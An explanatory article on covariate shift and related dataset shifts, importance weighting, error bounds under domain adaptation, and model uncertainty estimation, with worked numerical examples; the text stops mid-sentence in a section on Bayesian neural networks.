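# Covariate shift and uncertainty-aware models: predicting for a population the model was not trained on

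## What is covariate shift, and what else can change between training and use?

Covariate shift occurs when people use a predictive model on a population with a different mix of features from its training data, while the relation between those features and the outcome stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. A hospital that trains a model mostly on young patients and then applies it to old ones faces covariate shift, provided that patients of the same age and condition run the same risk in both settings. The problem can arise wherever people fit a rule to one set of examples and apply it to another, from sample surveys to spam filters.

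Uncertainty-aware models are one proposed safeguard. They indicate how far to trust each prediction, for example with a probability or a range of plausible values, and some can withhold a prediction. Their designers hope the stated uncertainty will be high for a case unlike anything in the training data. How much that helps depends on what has changed between training and use.

### What a test score assumes

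Supervised prediction starts from past cases with known outcomes. Each case has inputs, written x (such as a patient's age or the pixels of an X-ray), and an outcome, written y (such as whether the patient died). A learning algorithm searches a family of possible rules for one whose predictions are close to the known outcomes on average. A loss measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, the loss is commonly 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The average loss over a population, called the risk, is then the probability of a wrong prediction (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012, *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*).

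A model can score well on its training cases by memorising them, so developers hold some cases back for testing. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) used 70% of their patient records to train models that predict death in intensive care, 15% to tune them and 15% for the final test. If developers split patients at random, the test patients differ from the training patients only by chance. A good test score then shows that the model has learned something that carries over to new patients from the same source, but it is very little evidence of how the model will perform on patients from anywhere else.

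Formally, this assumption is that training cases and future cases are independent draws from one distribution. A slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, is often enough. It means that the order in which the cases arrive carries no information. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues note in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), the first book-length collection on the subject, that textbook methods assume that the conditions of training and use match.

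### Covariate, label and conditional shift

Write p for the source population, which supplied the labelled training data, and q for the target population, on which people use the model. Any joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) describes how common each kind of input is. The factor p(y | x) describes how outcomes are distributed among cases with the same input, which is what a model is trained to learn. Covariate shift means that q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y | x) equals p(y | x).

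In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Amos Storkey gives the example of using people's current smoking habits to predict whether they will have lung cancer in five years. If we set aside passive smoking and hidden common causes, as Storkey does, a public smoking ban changes the population's habits but not the risk for a person with given habits, so only p(x), the distribution of smoking habits, changes.

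Other things can change instead, and pneumonia can illustrate all of them. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a clinic that trains a model in August to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays, using records in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. The model flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. Since the model is still the same, the X-rays it receives must have changed.

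One possible reason is covariate shift. The clinic may have started taking in frail patients from a nursing home, whose X-rays show shadows more often, although a patient with a shadow is still as likely to have pneumonia as in August.

Another example is an outbreak in which pneumonia becomes more common but looks the same on an X-ray. This is label shift, which older papers call prior probability shift. The distribution of the outcome, p(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, p(x | y), stays fixed. Label shift is easy to mistake for covariate shift because the mix of inputs changes in both, but under label shift the rule the model learned, p(y | x), generally changes too. Suppose that the only input is whether the patient coughs, and that 80% of people with pneumonia cough, compared with 10% of everyone else. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 0.8% of patients who cough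 have pneumonia. At a prevalence of 5%, about 30% do. A model that learned the first figure will badly underestimate the risk during the outbreak, but anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct its probabilities with Bayes' rule.

Conditional shift is a change in p(y | x), so that the same input goes with different outcomes. It can happen when the definition of a disease is revised. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) note in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that COVID-19 had no code of its own in the international classification of diseases until April 2020, and that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A patient with the same lungs and X-ray could therefore be recorded as having pneumonia in February and something else in May. A model fitted to the February records would still predict pneumonia in May. If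 only the definition had changed, the model would flag the same share of patients as before, so monitoring its inputs and output would not reveal the shift.

Which kind of shift a forecaster should expect depends partly on the direction of cause and effect. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term covariate shift only for problems in which the inputs cause the outcome, as smoking causes cancer. They use prior probability shift only for problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. The reasoning is that the mechanism leading from cause to effect is the part most likely to stay the same when the population changes.

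Whether a change counts as covariate shift also depends on which inputs the developers chose to record. Suppose that pneumonia is present in 2% of young patients with a cough and 10% of old ones. If the share of old patients among those who cough rises from one fifth to three fifths, the overall risk given a cough rises from 3.6% to 6.8%. This is a covariate shift for a model that has age among its inputs. For a model whose only input is the cough, the same change is a conditional shift, because the risk attached to that input has nearly doubled. Butler and colleagues treat hidden common influences, such as age in the second model, as an especially important case in medicine.

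They also describe an imaginary sepsis model that fails when it moves to a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently there and try the standard remedy for covariate shift, which is to give more weight to training cases that resemble the new population. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment. The same patient produces different readings at each hospital, so a given reading no longer indicates the same risk. Converting the readings to a common scale fixes the problem. A difference in p(x) is therefore consistent with covariate shift but doesn't prove it. Several parts of the distribution can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought in 2012 that such combinations were rarer than the pure types, whereas Butler and colleagues consider them more common than not in healthcare.

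### An average over two groups

Even when the rule stays fixed, a model's average error can change a great deal. Let r(x) be the error rate of a trained model on cases with input x. The model's average error is the average of r(x) weighted by p(x) in the source population and by q(x) in the target population. Covariate shift changes these weights but not r(x).

Take a population made up of two groups, A and B, and suppose that the inputs reveal who belongs to which. In the source population A makes up 90% and B 10%. The model errs on 5% of A and on 20% of B. Its average error is

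0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

and a random test split will give that figure, apart from sampling noise. The developers then deploy the model in a place where A makes up 30% and B 70%. If the make-up of each group is otherwise as before, the average error becomes

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%

The error has more than doubled, although nothing about either group has changed and the model is identical. (Had the model gone to a place with only group A, its error would have fallen to 5%. Covariate shift can flatter a model as well as harm it.)

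This is the mild case, in which both groups occur in the training data and only their proportions differ. A test set of 1,000 people contains about 100 from group B, and the model gets about 20 of them wrong. If the developers break the errors down by group and know roughly what the new proportions will be, they can calculate the 15.5% error rate before the model is used. With 100 cases, the estimate for group B is rough, with a standard error of about four percentage points, but more data from group B would make it more precise.

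The severe case is when group B is absent from the source. The training and test data contain only group A, and the test error is 5%. In deployment, where group B makes up 70% of the population, the overall error is 1.5% plus 0.7 times the error on B. The error on B could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the overall error could be anywhere from 1.5% to 71.5%, and the test results don't narrow that range.

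### Overlap and extrapolation

Overlap, also known as common support, separates the mild case from the severe one. It requires that every kind of input that occurs in the target population have some chance of occurring in the source population. In symbols, p(x) must be above zero wherever q(x) is. *JAWS* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) states this in measure-theoretic terms, requiring the target inputs to be "absolutely continuous" with respect to the source inputs. The reverse need not hold. The source population may include any number of people unlike anyone in the target population, though including them may waste some effort.

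Without overlap, a model has to extrapolate. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, point out that under covariate shift the best possible rule for the source is still the best possible rule for the target, but a model fitted to data only approximates that rule, and the approximation can be arbitrarily bad where training cases are few or missing. For example, a model in which risk climbs steadily with age and one in which it turns sharply upward at 70 may fit patients between 20 and 60 equally well. The two models give different predictions for a patient of 85, and with no data from patients that old, the prediction depends on which form of model the developers chose at the start.

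In a comment at the end of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Shai Ben-David argues that assuming a fixed rule from inputs to outcomes is practically empty unless the rule is also restricted, for instance to be close to linear. Suppose every training case has outcome 1 and every target case has outcome 0. One fixed rule can produce both if the training data cover only inputs that go with 1 and the target data only inputs that go with 0. This meets the definition of covariate shift, but the training data are useless for predicting the target outcomes.

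Ben-David's objection also applies to the mild case. With many inputs, hardly any target patient exactly matches one in the training sample, so every prediction relies on some assumption that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Overlap is therefore a matter of degree in practice. For example, group B may make up 10% of the training data and still include nobody over 80 with kidney failure.

### One term, several meanings

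The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined "covariate shift" for the title of his 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. His defining sentence, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote it, mentions only the change in the inputs. But his correction method relies on the rule linking inputs to outputs staying the same, and later authors generally read this condition as part of his definition.

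Not everyone uses "covariate shift" in this sense. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one definition in the literature that applies the term to a change in p(y | x), which most authors exclude. Ulmer and colleagues count any difference between p(x) and q(x) as covariate shift, and note that Shimodaira's narrower sense does not apply in their setting. When they leave a group of patients out of training and a model then does badly on that group, the inputs may be unfamiliar, p(y | x) may differ for those patients, or both. The term "conditional shift" can also be confusing. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses it for a change in p(x | y), and uses "concept shift" for a change in p(y | x).

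### Two ways to score a model that gives probabilities

An error rate doesn't account for the model's confidence in its predictions. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration depends on both the model and the population. Suppose the model in the two-group example assigns 93.5% confidence to every prediction. It is perfectly calibrated in the source population, where its error is 6.5%. In the target population, only 84.5% of its predictions are right, so it is overconfident by nine percentage points. A model that assigned 95% confidence to its predictions for members of A and 80% to those for members of B would have stayed calibrated under any mixture of the two groups.

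The other measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that negative cases tend to score higher than positive ones. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would leave its AUC unchanged but make its probabilities too low.

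The AUC is popular in medicine because many outcomes are rare. In one of the two intensive-care datasets that Ulmer and colleagues used, about 13% of stays ended in death, so a rule that predicted survival for everybody would be right about 87% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5. Their standard neural network had an AUC of about 0.85, which means that in roughly 85 out of 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died.

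They also use the AUC to measure how well the model's uncertainty about its own predictions separates patients of a kind missing from the training data (the positive cases) from patients of a familiar kind (the negative cases). An AUC of 1 means that every unfamiliar patient received a higher uncertainty than every familiar one. At 0.5, the uncertainty doesn't help tell them apart, and below 0.5, the model tends to be more confident about the unfamiliar patients.

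## Why does a model err on a new population, and can reweighting its training data help?

The two-group example assumed error rates of 5% on group A and 20% on group B. Some of that gap may be noise in B's outcomes, which no model could remove. The rest comes from the model, and it can arise even if the same rule links inputs to outcomes in both groups. Either the model is too simple to represent the rule, or the training data contain too few cases like those in B for the model to learn the rule there. Giving some training cases more weight than others helps when the model is too simple, but it cannot supply missing data.

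### Models that are too simple

Suppose y = x², with no noise, and developers fit a straight line to cases whose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Least squares, which picks the line with the smallest average squared error, gives y = x − 1/6. Within the training range, this line is never off by more than 1/6. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. More cases between 0 and 1 would not help, because even an infinite number of them would produce the same line. For cases between 1 and 2, the best line is y = 3x − 13/6, which predicts 3.83 at x = 2.

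A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true rule. Byrd and Lipton (2018) point out in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that a straight line fitted to a curve has to make errors somewhere, and that the weight given to each training case determines where. An unweighted fit puts the errors where the source population has few cases, but the target population may have many cases there.

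The best available model for the source population can be wrong on every case in the target population. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with source inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one version, the outcome is 0 for inputs between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 for all others. The model must predict 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it, and the developers can choose only the cut-off. The best choice for the source population is 0.7, which errs only on the 10% of cases above 0.9. If the target population consists entirely of cases above 0.9, this model is always wrong there, while a cut-off of 1 would always be right.

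### Models with too little data

A model that allows curves can fit x², but it has the same problem as the predictions for the 85-year-old patient. The curves y = x² and y = x² + x(x − 0.5)(x − 1) both pass through the training points at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, but at x = 2 the first gives 4 and the second gives 7. More training points between 0 and 1 would not determine the value at 2, because a more complex curve could pass through them all and still give almost any value there.

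The training data in a region are often sparse. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, call prediction in such a region "weak" extrapolation, to distinguish it from prediction where there are no training cases. Reweighting is a method for weak extrapolation.

### The weighting identity

Let f be a model and L(f(x), y) its loss on a case. Under covariate shift, outcomes in the target population follow p(y | x), as they do in the source, so the target risk is

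∫∫ L(f(x), y) · p(y | x) · q(x) dy dx

Given overlap, multiplying and dividing by p(x) changes nothing:

∫∫ [q(x) / p(x)] · L(f(x), y) · p(y | x) · p(x) dy dx

This is an average over the source population of w(x) · L(f(x), y), where w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the importance weight. Developers can therefore estimate the error on the target population without any outcomes from it, by averaging the losses on source cases after multiplying each by w(x). Byrd and Lipton trace the idea to work on sample surveys and Monte Carlo simulation in the early 1950s.

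In the two-group example, A makes up 90% of the source and 30% of the target, so each member of A gets a weight of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. Each member of B gets 0.7/0.1 = 7. Take 1,000 labelled source cases, 900 from A and 100 from B, on which the model makes 45 and 20 errors. The weighted error rate is

(45 × 1/3 + 20 × 7) / 1,000 = 15.5%

which is the true error in the target population.

The estimate is correct on average, but 100 people carry most of the weight, which makes it less precise. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of this loss of precision. The weights sum to 900 × 1/3 + 100 × 7 = 1,000, and their squares sum to 900 × 1/9 + 100 × 49 = 5,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/5,000 = 200. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about three percentage points, close to what 200 cases drawn from the target population would give. With 1,000 target cases,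 it would be about one point.

### When weights improve the fit

Developers can also use the weights in training, by choosing the model with the smallest weighted loss. In the y = x² example, if the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 but people will use the model only between 0 and 1, the unweighted line is y = 2x − 2/3, with an average squared error of 0.089 in the target range. Cases below 1 are twice as common in the target as in the source, so they get a weight of 2, and cases above 1 get a weight of 0. The weighted line is y = x − 1/6, which reduces the error to 0.006. In the cut-off example, weighting moves the cut-off to the correct place and reduces the target error from 100% to nearly zero.

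Weighting can do equal harm if the rule has changed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues keep the training data and target inputs from their example but set every target outcome to 0. The unweighted cut-off of 0.7 is then always right on the target, and the weighted one is nearly always wrong. Without outcomes from the target population, developers cannot tell whether the rule has changed.

Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* shows when weighting helps models fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable by maximising a sum of one log-probability per case. Shimodaira multiplied each term by the case's weight. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter setting gives the true rule, the weighted estimate converges to the best available parameters for the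 target as data accumulate, and the unweighted estimate generally does not. If the model is well specified, both estimates converge to the true parameters, but the unweighted estimate is more precise, and in large samples no other weighting is more precise still.

Tian (2024) argues in *Lecture 3* that a well-specified model needs no weights. The true parameters give the highest expected log-probability at every input x, so they also give the highest average over any mix of inputs, including the source's and the target's. This is why a quadratic curve fitted to the x² data would be right on both ranges.

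Full weights make a fit unstable, so Shimodaira proposed raising every weight to a power between 0, which gives no weighting, and 1, which gives full weighting. With a power of one half, the weights in the two-group example become about 0.58 and 2.65, and the effective sample size rises from 200 to about 615. But group B, which makes up 70% of the target, then carries only 34% of the total weight.

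The best power varies from sample to sample. Developers usually choose such settings by cross-validation. They split the data into parts, train on all but one, measure the error on the part left out, and repeat for each part. Under covariate shift, this procedure measures the error on the source population, so Sugiyama and colleagues multiply each held-out loss by its importance weight. They prove that leaving out one case at a time, with this weighting, gives an unbiased estimate of the target risk of a model trained on one case fewer. The proof applies the weighting identity to each held-out case, so it holds for any model and any loss.

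One simulation fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points from a wavy curve. The training inputs centred on 1 and the test inputs on 2, and they overlapped so little that, by the formula above, the 150 points are equivalent to about 10. The simulation tried eleven powers from 0 to 1 and was repeated 1,000 times. Choosing the power by weighted cross-validation gave an average squared test error of 0.077, against 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation. Choosing it using the test errors themselves would have given 0.069. Noise in the outcomes accounts for about 0.063 of each figure. This case favours weighting because it has only one input and the model is badly misspecified.

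### Estimating the weights

The proof assumes the weights are known, but they rarely are. Each weight is a ratio of the densities p(x) and q(x), and estimating that ratio directly is usually better than estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* explains that the separate estimates tend to work badly because estimating a density is hard.

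One way to do so is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The developers pool the two sets, label each case by where it came from, and fit a model g(x) for the probability that a case with input x came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = [g(x) / (1 − g(x))] × (number of source cases / number of target cases)

Suppose the pool contains 1,000 cases from each population in the two-group example. Group A has 900 cases from the source and 300 from the target, so g is 300/1,200 = 0.25 and the weight is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Group B has 100 cases from the source and 700 from the target, so g is 700/800 = 0.875 and the weight is 0.875/0.125 = 7. The procedure needs inputs from the target population but no outcomes, and a hospital usually has its current patients' inputs long before it knows their outcomes.

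The estimated weights are least reliable where they are largest. If g(x) rises from 0.98 to 0.99, a difference that few classifiers can measure well, the weight rises from 49 to 99. The classifier may also separate the populations by a feature unrelated to the outcome, such as the format of a patient number. The weights then become extreme and the effective sample size falls, without any benefit.

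### Do large neural networks respond to weights?

Weighting the training cases affects a fitted model by changing which errors it makes when it cannot avoid them all. A large neural network can often classify every training case correctly, which leaves no errors to trade off. Byrd and Lipton tested whether weighting still affects such networks. In their main experiment, they trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and made mistakes on one class count up to 256 times as much as those on the other.

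Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had almost disappeared. The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, where each model's label was the majority vote of nine runs. Among single runs that differed only in their random starting point, the figure was 78%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect of the weights. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of it. Byrd and Lipton found this unsatisfactory because the strength of a penalty chosen for other reasons would then determine how much the weights count.

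*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple explanation for linear models. Once a model separates the two classes, further training with the usual loss moves the boundary towards the position farthest from the nearest cases on either side. Giving a case a weight of 7 is the same as including seven copies of it. The copies all lie at the same point, so the weight doesn't change the position the boundary moves towards.

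This describes where training ends up if it never stops. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved for linear models that the boundary approaches its final position extremely slowly, with a gap that shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of training steps. The weights affect the gap in the meantime, and they also affect the final position if no boundary separates the classes. Consistent with this, when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Practitioners normally stop after three or four.

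Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of reweighting to the loss function rather than the size of the network. The standard loss, cross-entropy, falls exponentially as a model becomes more confident in a correct answer, so the cases nearest the decision boundary eventually account for most of the loss, whatever their weights. They replaced it with a loss that falls more slowly, as a power of the confidence score, and proved that for linear models the final boundary then depends on the weights. On image data, their weighted loss gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy.

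These experiments bear only indirectly on covariate shift. Byrd and Lipton weighted the classes, which is the correction for label shift, and Wang and colleagues tested label shift and a change in the mix of subgroups. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, tested covariate shift directly by having networks sort images into animals and vehicles while the ratio of cats to dogs, or of cars to trucks, changed between training and test. Every method, including training without any shift, was right about 50.3% of the time, roughly what random guessing would achieve, so the fact that weighting made no difference is little evidence about whether weighting helps.

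Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. Shimodaira had shown that unweighted fitting is the best of the weighted methods for a well-specified model in large samples. Ge and colleagues prove that, given enough data, no method of any kind has a better worst-case error by more than a constant factor. The error caused by imperfect estimation is proportional to

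Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of training cases and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how sharply source and target cases would pin down each parameter. Tr, the trace, adds up the entries on the diagonal. The error is large if target predictions depend heavily on parameters about which the source data reveal little.

Suppose the rule is a line through the origin, y = bx plus noise, with x between 0 and 1 in the source and between 1 and 2 in the target. The trace is the average of x² in the target divided by its average in the source, or (7/3)/(1/3) = 7. The shift makes the estimation error seven times as large, but the error still shrinks as n grows, even though no training case lies in the target range. Developers can therefore extrapolate if they know the form of the rule.

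Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are flexible enough to be close to well specified. But their theorem requires a sample that is large relative to the number of parameters, and many neural networks have more parameters than training cases. They also report that Ma and colleagues proved in 2023 that unweighted fitting can be suboptimal for a family of flexible models with no fixed set of parameters, for which fitting with capped weights is optimal. For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues find that weighted likelihood is the best method in some worst cases, provided that the weights are bounded.

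A more flexible model therefore needs less reweighting of its training data, but more data from the region where people will use it. Even if reweighting the training data has no effect on a network, the network may still predict poorly for the target population.

### An upper limit on the target error

How much can the error grow? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit for yes-or-no predictions that does not assume covariate shift. Let H be the set of rules from which the developers choose. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

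target error ≤ source error + ½ · divergence + 4 √[(2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The source error is the quantity that an ordinary test set estimates.

The divergence measures how much the two populations differ in how often rules in H disagree with each other. Any two rules disagree on some share of each population's inputs, and half the divergence is the largest gap between those shares over all pairs of rules in H. Developers can approximate it from inputs alone by training a classifier to separate source from target, as they do to estimate weights. A more accurate classifier indicates a larger divergence.

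The square-root term accounts for sampling error, since developers estimate the divergence from m unlabelled cases from each population. The number d is the VC dimension of H, which measures flexibility as the largest number of cases to which the rules in H can assign every possible combination of labels.

Finally, λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H can achieve. It is large if no rule in H works for both populations, either because H is too simple or because the true rule has changed. Estimating λ requires some outcomes from the target.

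The proof compares the developers' rule with this best joint rule. On the source, the two rules disagree at a rate no higher than the sum of their error rates. On the target, their disagreement rate can be higher by at most half the divergence. Adding the joint rule's target error gives the limit.

In practice the limit is loose. If H contains two rules that disagree exactly on the members of group B, half the divergence in the two-group example is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The limit is then at least 6.5% + 60% = 66.5%, while the true error is 15.5%. The sampling term can also be large. It is 0.57 when d = 10, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The result is still useful because it shows what has to be small for a model to transfer safely. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that any general guarantee requires both a small divergence and a small λ, even under covariate shift.

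### Estimating the error before deployment

A more recent line of work leaves the model alone and uses the weights to predict how well it will perform. The doubts about large networks do not apply here, because the model is fixed and the weights enter only into an average of its losses. (The same weights can also adjust prediction intervals, as Prinster and colleagues do.)

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, apply this idea to intensive care. A hospital knows whether a patient's troponin, a marker of heart damage, was high only if a doctor ordered the test, and doctors order tests for patients who worry them. The patients with known outcomes are therefore not typical even of their own hospital. Ulichney and Coston correct for this with a second weight, in addition to the one for covariate shift. If doctors test one in four patients of a certain kind, this weight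 counts each tested patient of that kind four times.

Multiplying two estimated weights makes an average very unstable, so the method first fits a model that predicts the expected loss for each kind of patient and averages the predictions over the target hospital's patients. It then uses the weights only to correct that model's remaining errors, measured on source patients with known outcomes. Errors in the weights matter less this way because their effect is multiplied by the loss model's errors, and the product of two small errors is smaller than either.

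Ulichney and Coston used eICU, a collection of records from more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained models on one hospital with a typical mix of patients and estimated the models' error at three others: one with younger patients and more African American patients, one with more white patients, and one with older patients. In one experiment, they kept the real patient characteristics but simulated the outcomes and the decisions to test, so that they could check their estimates against the true error. Their method had the least bias at all three hospitals. Its typical total error was among the lowest, but a method that corrected only for covariate shift did about as well at the first hospital, and one that corrected only for selective testing did about as well at the second. At the third, the results were too uncertain to tell which method was best.

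They then used real outcomes from four laboratory tests. For some tests, including a marker of heart failure at the first two hospitals, the error measured at the training hospital was well below the error their method predicted elsewhere. Nobody can check whether those predictions were right, because the outcomes of untested patients are unknown. In further simulations, every method became biased when the rule linking inputs to outcomes changed, or when something unrecorded influenced both the outcome and the decision to test.

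### Groups with no cases

Ulichney and Coston also assume that the weights have a finite upper limit, and the two-group example shows why. With 100 members of B among 1,000 training cases, each has a weight of 7, and the effective sample size is 200. With 10 members, each has a weight of 70, and the effective sample size is about 20. With a single member, that person represents 70% of the target population and has a weight of 700, and the effective sample size is about 2.

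If the source contains no members of B, there is no one to upweight. The usual diagnostics can miss this problem. Every training case belongs to A and gets the same weight, 0.3, so the formula for effective sample size returns the full 1,000. Developers often rescale their weights to average 1, which here gives a weighted error of 5%, the same as the unweighted error. Without rescaling, the weighted error is 1.5%, which is only A's contribution to the total error on the target. Two signs do reveal the problem. The weights average 0.3, whereas correct weights average 1 over the source when the source includes every group in the target. A classifier trained to separate source from target would also identify the members of B with near certainty.

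If the source and target inputs do not overlap, no algorithm can guarantee accurate predictions on the target without target outcomes. Shai Ben-David objected that assuming a fixed rule is not enough by itself, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues turn that objection into a proof. They consider two rules that agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, so no data without target outcomes can tell them apart. Whatever the learner predicts, its error rates under the two rules add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time under one of them. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, make the same point about systems that learn by copying an expert. If the new situations do not overlap with the old ones, even an infinite number of labelled examples from the old ones cannot determine what the expert would do in the new ones.

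## How can a model estimate what it does not know?

A model makes predictions even for people unlike anyone in its training data, so users need a warning when those data do not support a prediction. Many classifiers attach a probability to each prediction, but that probability can be highest for the inputs least like the training data.

### Why a confident prediction need not be a familiar case

A two-class classifier typically computes a score s from the inputs and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s). Suppose a blood marker x lies between 0 and 2 in most sick patients and between −2 and 0 in most healthy ones, and training produces the score s = 2x. The probability of illness is 88% at x = 1 and 98% at x = 2. At x = 10, far beyond the training cases, it is 99.9999998%. The probability depends on the input's distance from the boundary between the classes,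 and an unfamiliar input can be very far from that boundary.

A neural network computes a more complicated score but usually converts it to a probability in a similar way. Kotelevskii and colleagues trained a network to separate two crescents of points. The probability it assigned to the most likely class was low only in the gap between the crescents, and was very high far from both.

### Noise and ignorance

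Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge. On the usual account, more data would reduce only epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveys attempts to make the distinction precise.

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, as the variance of y given x, and epistemic uncertainty as everything else. The amount of noise therefore depends on what the developers measure. All the uncertainty about the throw of a fair die is aleatoric if nobody measures anything about the throw, but measuring every relevant physical quantity would make the result predictable and reduce the aleatoric uncertainty to zero.

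Under covariate shift, p(y | x) does not change, so the noise at a given input is the same in the source and the target. But the model's excess error over the best possible rule can grow where training cases are missing. A warning about unfamiliar inputs should therefore come from the epistemic part of the model's uncertainty.

A common way to estimate that part is to build several models that all fit the training data and see how much their predictions differ. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the entropy is

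H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

The average entropy is the aleatoric estimate. The mutual information measures disagreement between the models and is the epistemic estimate.

If four models each give a patient a 0.5 probability of dying, the average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. If two models instead give 0.99 and two give 0.01, the average and the total uncertainty stay the same, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, which leaves 0.92 bits of disagreement. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating these two parts of the uncertainty separately, compares the second case to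 several doctors giving contradictory diagnoses.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that for a Bayesian model, mutual information also equals the expected excess loss from not knowing the true parameters, if the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. In the example, predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit. Knowing which pair of models was right would reduce the average loss to 0.08 bits, so the expected excess loss is 0.92 bits.

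For numerical outcomes, the law of total variance gives a similar split:

total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means

If four models predict hospital stays of 4, 4, 8 and 8 days, each with a variance of 9, the aleatoric estimate is 9, the epistemic estimate is 4 and the total is 13.

Both formulas use only the predictions of the given set of models. If all four models give a probability of 0.99, the total uncertainty is 0.08 bits and the disagreement is zero, whether the models learned this from a thousand similar patients or all extrapolate in the same way. The estimate is therefore useful only if the models' predictions differ where training data are lacking.

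### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over functions. The developers choose a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. This correlation usually falls as the distance between the inputs grows. Conditioning the distribution on the training data gives a mean and a variance at every input.

Suppose the function has a variance of 1 before any data arrive, its values at two ages d years apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/200), and each observation has a noise variance of 0.1. After one observation at age 60, the variance at any age is 1 − k²/1.1, where k is that age's correlation with 60. This gives 0.09 at age 60, 0.67 at 70 and 0.998 at 85. The variance increases away from the data because the kernel makes distant observations almost irrelevant.

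The exact computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training cases, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. Approximations save time by summarising the data with a small set of reference points.

Far from the data, the variance returns to its starting value, an assumption that may be impossible to test with the data. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs two Gaussian processes that are identical inside the training range but have different variances outside it, so no amount of data from inside the range can show which is right. The kernel also needs a sensible measure of distance, which is hard to find for images. For example, moving an X-ray a few pixels to one side changes most of its pixel values but not the diagnosis.

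### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, written θ, instead of one fixed value for each. The developers choose a prior distribution, and Bayes' rule gives more probability to weights that fit the training data. The prediction for a new input x* averages over the resulting posterior distribution:

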